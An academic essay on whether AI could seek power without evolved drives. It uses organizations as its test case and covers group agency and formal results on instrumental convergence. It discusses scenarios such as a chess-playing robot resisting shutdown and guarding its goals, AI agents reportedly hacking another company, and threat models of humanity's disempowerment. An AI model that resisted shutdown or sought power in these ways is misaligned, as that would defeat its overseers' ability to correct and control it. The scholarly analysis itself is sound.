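# Organizations as power-seeking agents without evolved drives

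## The argument from organizations and what it claims

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence could come to seek power if nobody built that aim into it. Part of the dispute is about where power-seeking comes from. Humans and many other animals compete for rank, and biologists trace that behaviour to natural selection. Some writers infer that a machine that did not evolve will not want power. Others point to organizations such as firms, government agencies, churches and political parties, which are lasting groups with members, roles, and rules for deciding and acting in their own name. An organization has no genes or hormones of its own, yet many organizations expand, defend their budgets and outlive their founders. If they can seek power without a biology, perhaps an AI system can too.

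### Why AI might have no wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short essay for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue against fearing AI. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built drives to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through that process, so they had no need of a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They say the opposite view feels natural because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate a group and so to reproduce, and we now tend to confuse intelligence with dominance.

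Zador and LeCun expect AI to lack evolved drives, meaning motives, such as the wish for status or dominance, that an animal has because natural selection favoured ancestors who had them. Their evidence comes from other intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone; the females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. In a 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun gave a different explanation, saying that evolution hardwired the drive into humans because they are a social species with a hierarchical organization, whereas orangutans are not social and would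 have no use for it.

These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the more sociable sex of elephants is the one without a hierarchy. Both support the modest point that intelligence and the urge to dominate do not always occur together. But every animal in the comparison has evolved drives, so the comparison cannot settle whether power-seeking has any other source. A capable agent with no evolved drives would be a better test, and organizations are the most familiar candidates.

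The claim has been restated recently, for example by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose *What Does AI Want?* (2026) bases it on two uses of the word "goal". In his account, an evolved creature has non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and serve a self it is impelled to preserve. A digital system, he says, has only narrow, context-dependent targets that somebody programmed, with no self behind them, and will do nothing unless someone asks it something. A firm fits neither description very well, because it has no nervous system but still acts without waiting for someone to ask it a question.

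LeCun has not changed his position. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view of several recent incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun blames poor oversight and inadequate containment, and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, the agents broke into another company's computers in the course of an assignment, with no wish to dominate anyone, which is close to what his opponents have long worried about.

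### The argument in steps

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, autonomy, influence, continued existence or other means of achieving many possible goals. This definition covers conduct whatever the motive, so it applies both to a chimpanzee that fights for rank because it craves rank and to a charity that builds up a reserve fund to keep its clinics running. Zador and LeCun write mainly about the craving, while their critics write mainly about the conduct, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

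Reconstructed step by step, the argument runs:

1. Organizations pursue growth, survival and influence.
2. This pursuit is not merely their members' evolved ambition.
3. It arises through selection among organizations and through instrumental reasoning.
4. Both mechanisms could act on AI.

So AI could seek power without evolved drives.

The opening premise combines growth, survival and influence, which can occur separately. Webvan, an online grocer, started deliveries in the San Francisco area in 1999, spread quickly to other American cities and went bankrupt in 2001. It grew, but it did not last or gain much influence over the grocery trade. Nishiyama Onsen Keiunkan, a hot-spring inn in Japan, traces its founding to the year 705 and is still a single inn, so it has survived with hardly any growth or influence. The 9/11 Commission, which the United States set up in 2002 to investigate the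 attacks of the year before, had influence without growth or survival. It had a staff of about eighty and closed in 2004, and Congress then reorganized the country's intelligence services largely along the lines it had recommended. Evidence that firms try to expand is therefore not evidence that they try to survive, and neither fact would show that they try to control others. Having any of these things also does not show that an organization pursued it, since an inn can last thirteen centuries partly by luck.

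The argument against Zador and LeCun depends mostly on the premise about members' ambition. They could accept that firms seek power and reply that firms consist of primates. On what might be called the reductionist reading, members' personal motives fully explain an organization's power-seeking, so organizations are an indirect case of evolved drives. The word "merely" in the premise allows executives' ambition to contribute a great deal to that power-seeking, as long as it does not explain all of it.

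The argument offers two mechanisms for what remains. The first is selection among organizations, in which the population changes because organizations with some traits survive, grow or attract imitators more than others. The second is instrumental reasoning, which means working out that money, allies or continued existence would help with whatever the organization is for. This reasoning underlies instrumental convergence, the thesis that some instrumental goals, including power, serve a wide range of final goals.

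The argument's conclusion depends on whether selection or instrumental reasoning explains why organizations seek power. If selection explains it, organizations show that power-seeking needs no biology, but one could still claim that it needs selection of some kind. If instrumental reasoning explains it, that weaker claim fails too. LeCun addressed instrumental reasoning when he defended the essay in a public exchange with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, among others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and cited the absence of domination among orangutans as evidence. Organizations are a better test of this than orangutans, because nobody has wired an instinct for power into a ministry. If ministries nonetheless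 pursue power hard, and the ambition of their officials cannot account for it, then instrumental goals or selection must be stronger than LeCun allows.

The argument still has to move from organizations to AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, considers the instrumental part of this step nearly obvious. Quanta Magazine's sceptical article *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports his claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. Boudry thinks such arguments rest on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect.

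Boudry is more worried about selection. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he accepts that Darwinian selection works on AI systems as well as on living things, and asks who controls reproduction. Dog breeders also select, and they get docile dogs. LeCun made a similar argument about the market when he told TIME that nobody would buy an AI with a goal of dominating people. Boudry thinks the danger would come from AI systems that copy themselves in the wild, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

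According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. After Boudry objected, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed out in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees with them about the threat from uncontrolled evolution and disputes only how close it is. So as far as selection goes, these authors all accept the "could" in the fourth premise but disagree about the likelihood.

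Another doubt is whether organizations and software are comparable. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, class empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. Companies also borrow ideas from their competitors, so their traits do not come from a single line of descent. If selection works only loosely on organizations, their behaviour is poor evidence of what strict selection would or would not do to software.

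### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument as numbered supports the weak conclusion that power-seeking does not require evolved drives. People often take it to support a much stronger one, that AI will probably seek power. A single organization that demonstrably sought power for reasons beyond its members' ambition would be enough to establish the weak conclusion. Establishing the strong one would require showing that developers will build AI systems on which these mechanisms act, that the mechanisms usually produce power-seeking when they act, and that nothing else in the systems outweighs them.

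Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. Bostrom says that certain instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Applied to power, the claims are that it would help with many goals and that many agents will seek it. The first does not guarantee the second, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

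Power-seeking also varies in degree. Most people pursue money, far fewer pursue it at serious expense to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AI agents would pursue power to that last degree, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to show this.

His distinctions apply easily to organizations. Nearly every hospital could use more revenue, but that does not make a given hospital likely to defraud its insurers, and committing such fraud would still be far from trying to take control of the country. Extensive evidence that agencies seek bigger budgets would therefore support the claim that agents without evolved drives commonly seek some power, but it would not by itself support a forecast of takeover.

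The weak conclusion is still useful because, if it is true, the absence of evolution is not a reason for calm, as Zador and LeCun claim it is. Their calm might be justified on other grounds, and LeCun has offered some.

### The argument from containment

One of those grounds draws on organizations too. It begins from the same premise as the argument above and heads somewhere else:

1. Organizations pursue growth, survival and influence.
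2. Societies have mostly kept them within bounds.
3. Societies could use comparable means on AI.

So societies might keep a power-seeking AI within bounds as well.

LeCun made the core of this argument in the 2019 debate. He wrote that humanity has dealt with misaligned values for millennia by teaching children how to behave and passing laws for adults, and that it does the same even for "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He conceded that efforts to align these entities occasionally fail, and called such failures a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. He also expected AI to be the easier case. A law can only penalize a company's conduct from outside, whereas engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.

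Russell and Bengio found the same companies less reassuring. Bengio mentioned firms that lie to sell cigarettes or oil, and very powerful corporations that act legally but immorally. Russell pointed to Facebook, which by LeCun's own account had maximized clicks and then stopped. Russell thought this showed that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, and that because the corporation itself had a fixed objective, profit, "we cannot switch it off".

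Both arguments could be sound. AI could seek power without evolved drives, and societies could still contain it. But supporting them takes different historical evidence. One clear instance is enough for the weak conclusion, while the case for containment depends on how often it succeeds and how many failures are tolerable. Bengio suspected that the participants really disagreed about how much risk to tolerate, since LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned values in AI, while Russell, with human survival at stake, was not. Companies have evaded their regulators for years at a time and societies have recovered, but the history of companies can't settle whether a society could recover from the same lapse with a highly capable AI.

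The premise about members' ambition also matters for containment, and it poses a problem for LeCun either way. If corporations seek power for reasons beyond the evolved motives of the people inside them, they are a counterexample to what he and Zador claimed in 2019. If they seek power only because those people do, then the laws that restrain corporations work by threatening and rewarding human beings, and their success is weak evidence that laws could restrain a machine that doesn't fear prison.

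## Whether an organization can have goals of its own

The premise that organizations pursue growth, survival and influence assumes that an organization can have goals. Everyday speech is a poor guide to whether it can. Newspapers write that a bank wants to enter a new market, but weather forecasters also say that a storm is trying to turn north, without meaning that the storm has an aim. If talk about an organization's goals is equally loose, the premise is about the people inside it and poses little challenge to Zador and LeCun. Some philosophers think the talk is often literally true. They call an organization a group agent if it forms and acts on beliefs and goals attributable to the group as a whole.

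### What makes a decision the company's own

The American philosopher Peter French made an early case for this view in 1979. In *Corporate Moral Agency*, a later version of the argument, he starts from what he calls a company's internal decision structure. It consists of an organization chart, which lays out the posts, their levels and who answers to whom, and a set of recognition rules, which determine what counts as a company decision. Some rules concern procedure, such as whether the board voted, and others concern content, requiring a decision to fit the company's general policy. French compares the arrangement to chess, in which the game is more than the movement of any single piece.

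Suppose that a bank's credit committee approves a loan to a shipyard and a manager signs the papers. We can describe this as the manager signing or as the bank lending, and the reasons for each can differ. The manager signs because it is her job, while the bank lends because its policy is to expand in shipping and its analysts judge the shipyard to be sound. On French's account, when an act carries out established policy in this way, a corporate desire and a corporate belief have together caused it, and the corporation has acted intentionally. French also argued that corporations are full moral persons with rights and duties, a much stronger claim than the argument about AI requires.

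French's critics replied that charts and rulebooks often misdescribe how companies decide. Paperwork alone therefore can't show that a goal belongs to the company. If a founder settles a merger over dinner and the board ratifies it the following week, the company has followed its procedure and the merger may fit its policy, but the founder alone made the decision.

### Beliefs, goals and action

The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), look at how a system behaves to decide whether it is an agent. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes their view in three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency. An agent has representational states, which are its beliefs about how things are, and motivational states, which are its desires or goals about how things should be. It can also process these states and act on them.

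Their opening example is a robot that moves around a table top, detects cylinders that have fallen over and sets them upright. Its record of which cylinders are down works as a belief, its standing tendency to get them all upright works as a goal, and its movements follow from the two together. This is a functionalist account, which means it identifies a belief or a goal by the job it does rather than by neurons, feelings or ancestry.

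An organization can have states that do the same jobs. A sales forecast can guide a firm's purchases whether or not it is right. Another example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The bridge had no light to show whether the doors were shut. Under the company's procedures, the captain assumed they were unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did. He believed the doors were shut because the company's way of working contained that assumption, and another captain following the same procedure would also have sailed on it.

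### The discursive dilemma

These conditions don't settle whether a group's beliefs and goals are just those of most of its members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that they sometimes have to differ from the majority's for the group to stay consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, which Pettit calls the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges.

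One of their examples is a company that its employees own. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them could bear the loss of pay. Three of them judge as follows:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the rise? |
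|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, since each rejects one premise and therefore the conclusion. The bottom row is inconsistent because a different pair of employees supports each premise, but no one supports all three.

Whatever the company does, it must either overrule a majority or contradict itself. It could vote only on the conclusion and keep the pay rise, but that decision would contradict the reasons a majority accepts. It could vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, but it would then give up a pay rise that every member wanted to keep. It could also overrule the majority on one of the premises.

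Changing the voting threshold would not help. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always give a rational result while meeting three modest requirements: it must handle any combination of individually rational views, treat the members equally, and settle each proposition based only on who accepts it, using the same rule for every proposition. A rational result here is complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both), and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

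A court can contradict itself even when each of its judges is consistent. Suppose the law makes a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One of three judges finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two judges therefore accept that the contract was valid, two that there was a breach, and two that the defendant is not liable. A procedure that counts judges equally and applies the same rule to every proposition must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If the court accepts them, it holds that there was a valid contract and a breach but no liability. If it rejects them, it holds that the defendant is liable even though the contract was invalid. Both results are contradictory under the law. The full theorem extends the result to any group of two or more.

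The same problem can build up over months, since few organizations decide everything at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three equal wings, all of which refuse to borrow. One wants lower taxes and no extra defence spending. Another wants more defence spending and would keep taxes as they are to pay for it. The third wants both lower taxes and more defence spending, and would cut other spending. Two wings support the tax cut in January, two support the defence increase in June, and two vote against other cuts in September. Nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake, but the party now has a set of policies that it cannot carry out without borrowing.

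The party has to override the September majority or take back one of its earlier promises. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows a purpose will face this dilemma and must resolve it by applying the discipline of reason to the group as a whole. Voters will hold the party to what it said in January, whatever most of its members think of the consequences in September.

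Group attitudes are therefore not a simple function of members' attitudes. Knowing how the three employees felt about giving up the rise would not be enough to predict what their company would do. One would also need to know their views on the danger, the guard and the loss, as well as the procedure. The members' views taken together may still determine everything the group accepts. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this dependence "holistic" and notes that in extreme cases a group can hold an attitude none of its members shares.

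The theorem shows that organizations can end up in this position, but not how often they do. Employees who foresaw the outcome could also avoid it. If the first employee voted against her own belief that the danger was serious, that premise would fail and everyone would keep the pay rise. And an organization that does whatever its owner says doesn't face the dilemma, because the theorem requires equal treatment of members.

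### Objections to group agency

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that explanations of social events must ultimately refer to what individual people do and think. Its supporters can accept everything in the table. They can explain the company's decision by listing the employees' judgments, the procedure and the employees' reasons for sticking to it, without mentioning the company's beliefs. List agrees that a group cannot act unless some of its members act, and that what they do determines what it does. But he uses the impossibility results to argue that this does not make the group's attitudes reducible to its members' attitudes.

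Individualists seem to be right that the results defeat only a crude reduction, one that takes each question separately. A better reason for keeping the group in the explanation is that its members change. A supermarket chain may keep undercutting its rivals through four chief executives and a complete turnover of buyers. The individual biographies would explain each price cut, but they would not show that someone else in the same job would probably have made it too.

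Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group becomes an agent. Pettit says that people form a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it seems that only an agent could undertake this, and the group is not an agent yet. The puzzle is less serious for most modern organizations, because their founders can act as individuals when they sign a charter, the legal document that creates an organization, and agree to follow its procedures. Informal groups that gradually start acting together without anyone having set up a procedure are harder to explain this way.

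Other critics regard all talk of group goals as shorthand. On this view, saying that Microsoft intends to increase its profits means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend it. List answers that social scientists cannot explain how certain collectives behave without treating them as agents, and that if we must treat something as an agent to explain it, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. He points out that economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, with the same theory of rational choice that they apply to people. A profit-maximizing firm may even fit that theory better than any human.

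It matters whether ascribing goals to an organization is indispensable or merely useful. Biologists find it useful to treat genes as if they were trying to spread, but few think a gene has a goal. Economists who model a firm as one rational actor may likewise be simplifying a body whose departments want different things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. List treats such predictive success only as evidence of agency, and also asks whether the thing really has states that function as beliefs and goals. A firm does better than a gene on this test, because an investigator can find forecasts and targets in its files and trace the orders that followed from them.

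The remaining objection is that organizations feel nothing, so a ministry cannot want a larger budget in the way that a hungry animal wants food. A few philosophers would dispute the premise. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Most defenders of group agency instead reply that agency does not require consciousness. Their three conditions for agency do not mention consciousness, and the cylinder robot meets them without being conscious.

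Power-seeking, in the sense used here, is a matter of conduct. A critic could object that a forecast in a filing cabinet is about next year's sales only because conscious people read it that way. The critic may be right, and that would be a reason to deny that organizations have minds, but the forecast would still affect the firm's orders in the same way. The objection therefore bears on whether a ministry can crave power but doesn't settle whether it can seek power.

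### Firms, churches, parties, markets and crowds

An ordinary firm easily meets the three conditions. An airline keeps accounts and forecasts demand, its board sets targets, and its managers buy aircraft and close routes based on these records, forecasts and targets. If demand is lower than forecast, the managers revise the forecast and adjust their purchases to match.

Churches vary more. The Roman Catholic Church has an official doctrine, a legal code and a central authority that appoints bishops, so it can adopt a policy and carry it out across continents. In the Southern Baptist Convention in the United States, congregations choose their own pastors, and the Convention can expel a congregation but cannot run one. Among Baptists, the congregation makes many of the decisions that a Catholic would attribute to the Church. If "the church" means all Christian believers, it has no way to make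 decisions.

Political parties vary just as widely in how separate their goals are from their members' goals. For years Geert Wilders was the only formal member of the Dutch Party for Freedom, so the party's goals were almost impossible to separate from his. The party behaved like an agent, since it had a programme and pursued it in parliament, but the discursive dilemma cannot arise in a group with one member. A mass party with a congress, an executive and a published manifesto is a much better example of an organization with goals of its own.

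A market does not act to bring about any outcome, but it is the hardest of these cases because it can look purposeful. Prices reflect information from thousands of traders, and when a good runs short, its price rises, demand falls and the shortage eases. This happens because buyers and sellers each respond to the price for their own reasons. An economist who has described their responses gains nothing by adding that the market wanted the shortage to end. The company that runs a stock exchange, by contrast, is an agent by the same standards as an airline, with rules to enforce and fees to collect.

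List also excludes crowds, such as the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment. He adds that cooperation alone is not enough. When workers strike or villagers build something together, they may share an intention, but the agents are still the individuals. Pettit (2023) helps clarify what they lack by distinguishing five elements of group agency: flexible purposes, members who acquiesce, a voice that they authorize, a way of constructing what that voice will say, and a capacity for commitment. A crowd of protesters has none of these securely. It begins to turn into an organization if it elects a committee, agrees on demands and lets the committee negotiate.

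Whether an organization has goals therefore depends on how it works, and some barely qualify. The premise about growth, survival and influence applies best to organizations that can make decisions and ensure they are followed.

### List's parallel with artificial intelligence

List thinks that group agents and AI systems are alike in an important way, since both are entities other than individual human beings that pursue goals and can affect the social world. He suggests that we could regard group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. On this view, agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in animals, electronic in computers and social in organizations.

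The comparison supports part of the case against Zador and LeCun. If a state of an agent counts as a goal because of what it does, the goal does not have to come from natural selection. But organizations are made of people, who have evolved drives. Group agents therefore show that a goal need not be located in any single brain, but they do not show that power-seeking can arise without any brains.

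After the *Herald* disaster, an inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the deaths. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and thinks holding the company itself responsible could have prevented it. He expects similar gaps when autonomous AI systems do harm even though everyone involved was careful. He therefore proposes that regulators permit such systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if somebody has accepted liability.

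In a published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a critic of this proposal objects that moral AI is still highly theoretical, so the requirement could keep a medical system off the market even if it diagnosed patients better than doctors do. Transferring the liability would put the cost on people who, by List's own assumption, were not fully to blame. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients without keeping the system off the market or charging those people.

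The critic also sees important differences between organizations and AI systems. A board controls a corporation, whereas nobody may have comparable control over a tool that keeps adapting after it is sold. A group is made up of its members, some of whom accept legal responsibility when they take office, but an AI system has no such members. List had already conceded much of this in 2021, when he wrote that group agents are formed from human agents, while people usually only design and deploy AI systems. The reply does not challenge his claim that both groups and AI systems can have goals, but it does weaken the hope, central to the argument from containment, that legal methods devised for companies will also work for AI systems.

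### The sense of "goal" that the premise needs

For the premise about growth, survival and influence to be true, an organization has to keep acting towards an outcome and try other means when one fails. A thermostat does not meet this standard, because it has no other response to try if the boiler breaks. For the goal to belong to the organization and not just to whoever leads it, the effort should also outlast a change of leaders. The organization does not have to be conscious, be a moral person or want something that none of its members wants.

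Many organizations have goals in the sense that they keep pursuing the same end as their people and methods change. The charity now called the Royal National Lifeboat Institution has worked to save people at sea since 1824, although its founders are long dead and its crews have replaced oars with engines. Organizations can pursue their own survival in this sense too. A company that runs short of cash may cut its dividend, then sell a subsidiary, then ask its banks for more time, and a new chief executive who arrives halfway through will usually carry on. An inn that lasts for centuries only because no disaster strikes it is not pursuing survival in this way. The company's conduct alone does not reveal its motive, however, because it would behave in much the same way whether its managers feared losing their jobs or had calculated that a bankrupt company earns nothing for its shareholders.

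## How power becomes useful for almost any goal

A manager may keep a company solvent as a means of earning money for its shareholders. She could do the same if the company existed to cure malaria or print hymn books, since bankruptcy would end that work too. The instrumental convergence thesis applies this reasoning to agents in general. If it holds, we can predict some of an agent's behavior, including some power-seeking, without knowing its ultimate goals.

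### The chess robot and the tax return

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published conference talk, is a robot that only wants to play chess. It will try to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't play. More energy and matter would help it play, and it has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. It will also guard its goal, because a later version of itself that wanted something else would play less chess. The robot will do all this without fearing death or enjoying power, as long as it wants to play chess and can plan.

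Omohundro assumes that such a system will come to maximize expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is (its utility), averages the utilities of each action's possible results, weighted by their probability, and picks the action with the highest average. Agents that don't do this can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying for tickets and never end up better off. Omohundro thinks that competitors in markets and in nature push agents towards consistency by exploiting such weaknesses, and that a self-improving AI would remove even the weaknesses nobody had exploited yet.

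In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) is less sure about that last step, because an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves some effort. But he accepts the main idea and gives it the general form that later writers discuss. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

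Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. The example is also relevant to LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals move agents much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, because millions of people file their taxes every year without any urge to do it.

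Bostrom also set limits on the thesis that people often leave out when they repeat it. Better technology may not be worth the resources it takes. An agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that competes with others of similar power may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, or that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a related point about AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. A lower chance of winning also weakens their motive to fight, because cooperation becomes the better option. Most organizations are in a similar position, since they face rivals of their own size and a more powerful state.

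### A bequest and three possible buildings

A small example shows what supports the thesis and what can weaken it. Suppose a charity inherits enough money for one building, which could be a clinic, a school or a library. We don't know which one its trustees prefer. They can sign a contract today that commits them to the clinic, or keep the money and choose among all three next year.

There are six ways to rank three buildings without ties. In two of them the clinic comes first, and the trustees are indifferent between signing and waiting because they will build the clinic either way. In the other four the school or the library comes first, and they prefer to wait. So even if they don't value flexibility for its own sake, trustees with a random ranking prefer to wait in two cases out of three, and no ranking makes them prefer to sign. With ten possible buildings, the share would be nine in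 ten.

Now suppose waiting has a cost, perhaps because builders' prices are rising. A ranking is no longer enough to predict the choice, because we need to know how much more the trustees want a school than a clinic. Let the value of each building to them be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Let waiting subtract *c* from the value of whatever they build. They will wait only if the better of the other two buildings is worth over *c* more than the clinic.

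If the clinic is worth *u*, the chance that neither of the other buildings is worth more than *u* + *c* is (*u* + *c*)², so the chance that at least one is worth more is 1 − (*u* + *c*)². Once *u* exceeds 1 − *c*, neither can be worth more than *u* + *c*. Integrating the chance that at least one is worth more from *u* = 0 to 1 − *c* gives the share of trustees who wait, which is 2/3 − *c* + *c*³/3. The same calculation for ten buildings gives the last column.

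| Cost of waiting | Share who wait, three buildings | Share who wait, ten buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 40% |

With three possible buildings, a penalty of about 0.17 for waiting is enough to put the trustees who wait in a minority. Even a tiny penalty gives the third of trustees who wanted the clinic all along a reason to sign, because they were otherwise indifferent between signing and waiting. The range of possible goals also matters, since it is worth accepting a larger penalty to keep ten options open than to keep three.

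These percentages depend on how we drew the values. If trustees typically thought the three buildings were almost equally good, a much smaller cost would persuade most of them to sign. So it would help to know what we can conclude about power without assuming how the values are distributed.

### What Tarsney proves

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent moving through a decision tree. The agent chooses at some branching points and chance decides at others, until the agent reaches one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). From any position in the tree, each strategy the agent could follow gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random under three deliberately weak assumptions. Swapping the labels on the outcomes doesn't change the probability of an assignment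 of utilities, no region of possible assignments has zero probability, and the agent is certain, or as good as certain, to care about something.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, based on how a random agent chooses between a higher and a lower position on any scale that ranks positions. The scale is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of generating utilities that meets his conditions.

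In his framework, power is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways and proves a different result for each.

| A position gives more power than another if its lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's and some more | Strict |
| include all of the other's with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's and some more | Weak only |
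| include a relabelled copy with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

The trustees who lose nothing by waiting belong in the top row, because they can still build the clinic next year. Tarsney's agents toss a coin when they are indifferent, so five in six of them would wait. Survival usually belongs in the top row too, because a destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent could generally get the same result by choosing to do nothing. Money and computing power fit the row about room to spare, at least roughly, since they can raise the chance of success at almost anything.

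If power just means being able to get what you want, its usefulness may seem true by definition. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but they also imply, less obviously, that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

A larger difficulty is that real choices seldom fit the table. If the trustees can't get the clinic next year on today's terms, waiting no longer includes everything that signing offers. Tarsney acknowledges that most choices close off something, and he proves that no measure can rank every position by power and still predict what random agents choose.

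His proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent. With three possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule one out and face an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, for whom two outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, expects a utility of 1 from ruling out the worthless outcome and 4/5 from raising the probability of a perfect one. A demanding agent, which values only one outcome, expects 1/2 in the first position and 3/5 in the second. The easily pleased agent therefore prefers the first position and the demanding agent the second, so we can't say which position an agent is likelier to want without knowing which kind is more common.

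Near-absolute power largely avoids this problem. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty can rule out what it dislikes and secure what it likes, so both easily pleased and demanding agents would want that power. Tarsney expects it to tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless they already have very good prospects or the attempt would require great sacrifices. But organizations mostly operate among many competing agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything like near-absolute power. In that kind of world, he thinks convergence might be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

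### From useful to likely, and from likely to catastrophic

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. He then proves that if a superintelligent agent's desires are chosen at random, they are as likely to favour one option as the other in any single choice between two.

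This seems to contradict Tarsney only because Tarsney and Gallow describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets the agent care about how it reached a result, so building a clinic straight away and building one after a year's wait are separate outcomes. The bequest would then have four outcomes, one from signing and three from waiting. If we draw their values independently from the same distribution, waiting leads to the best outcome three times in four. So Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, along with biases towards keeping one's desires and leaving less to chance.

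He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible plans than stopping, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play. The example is contrived, but it shows that having more options ahead doesn't guarantee surviving to use them.

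In Thorstad's terms, Goal Realization is the claim that power would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to seek it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

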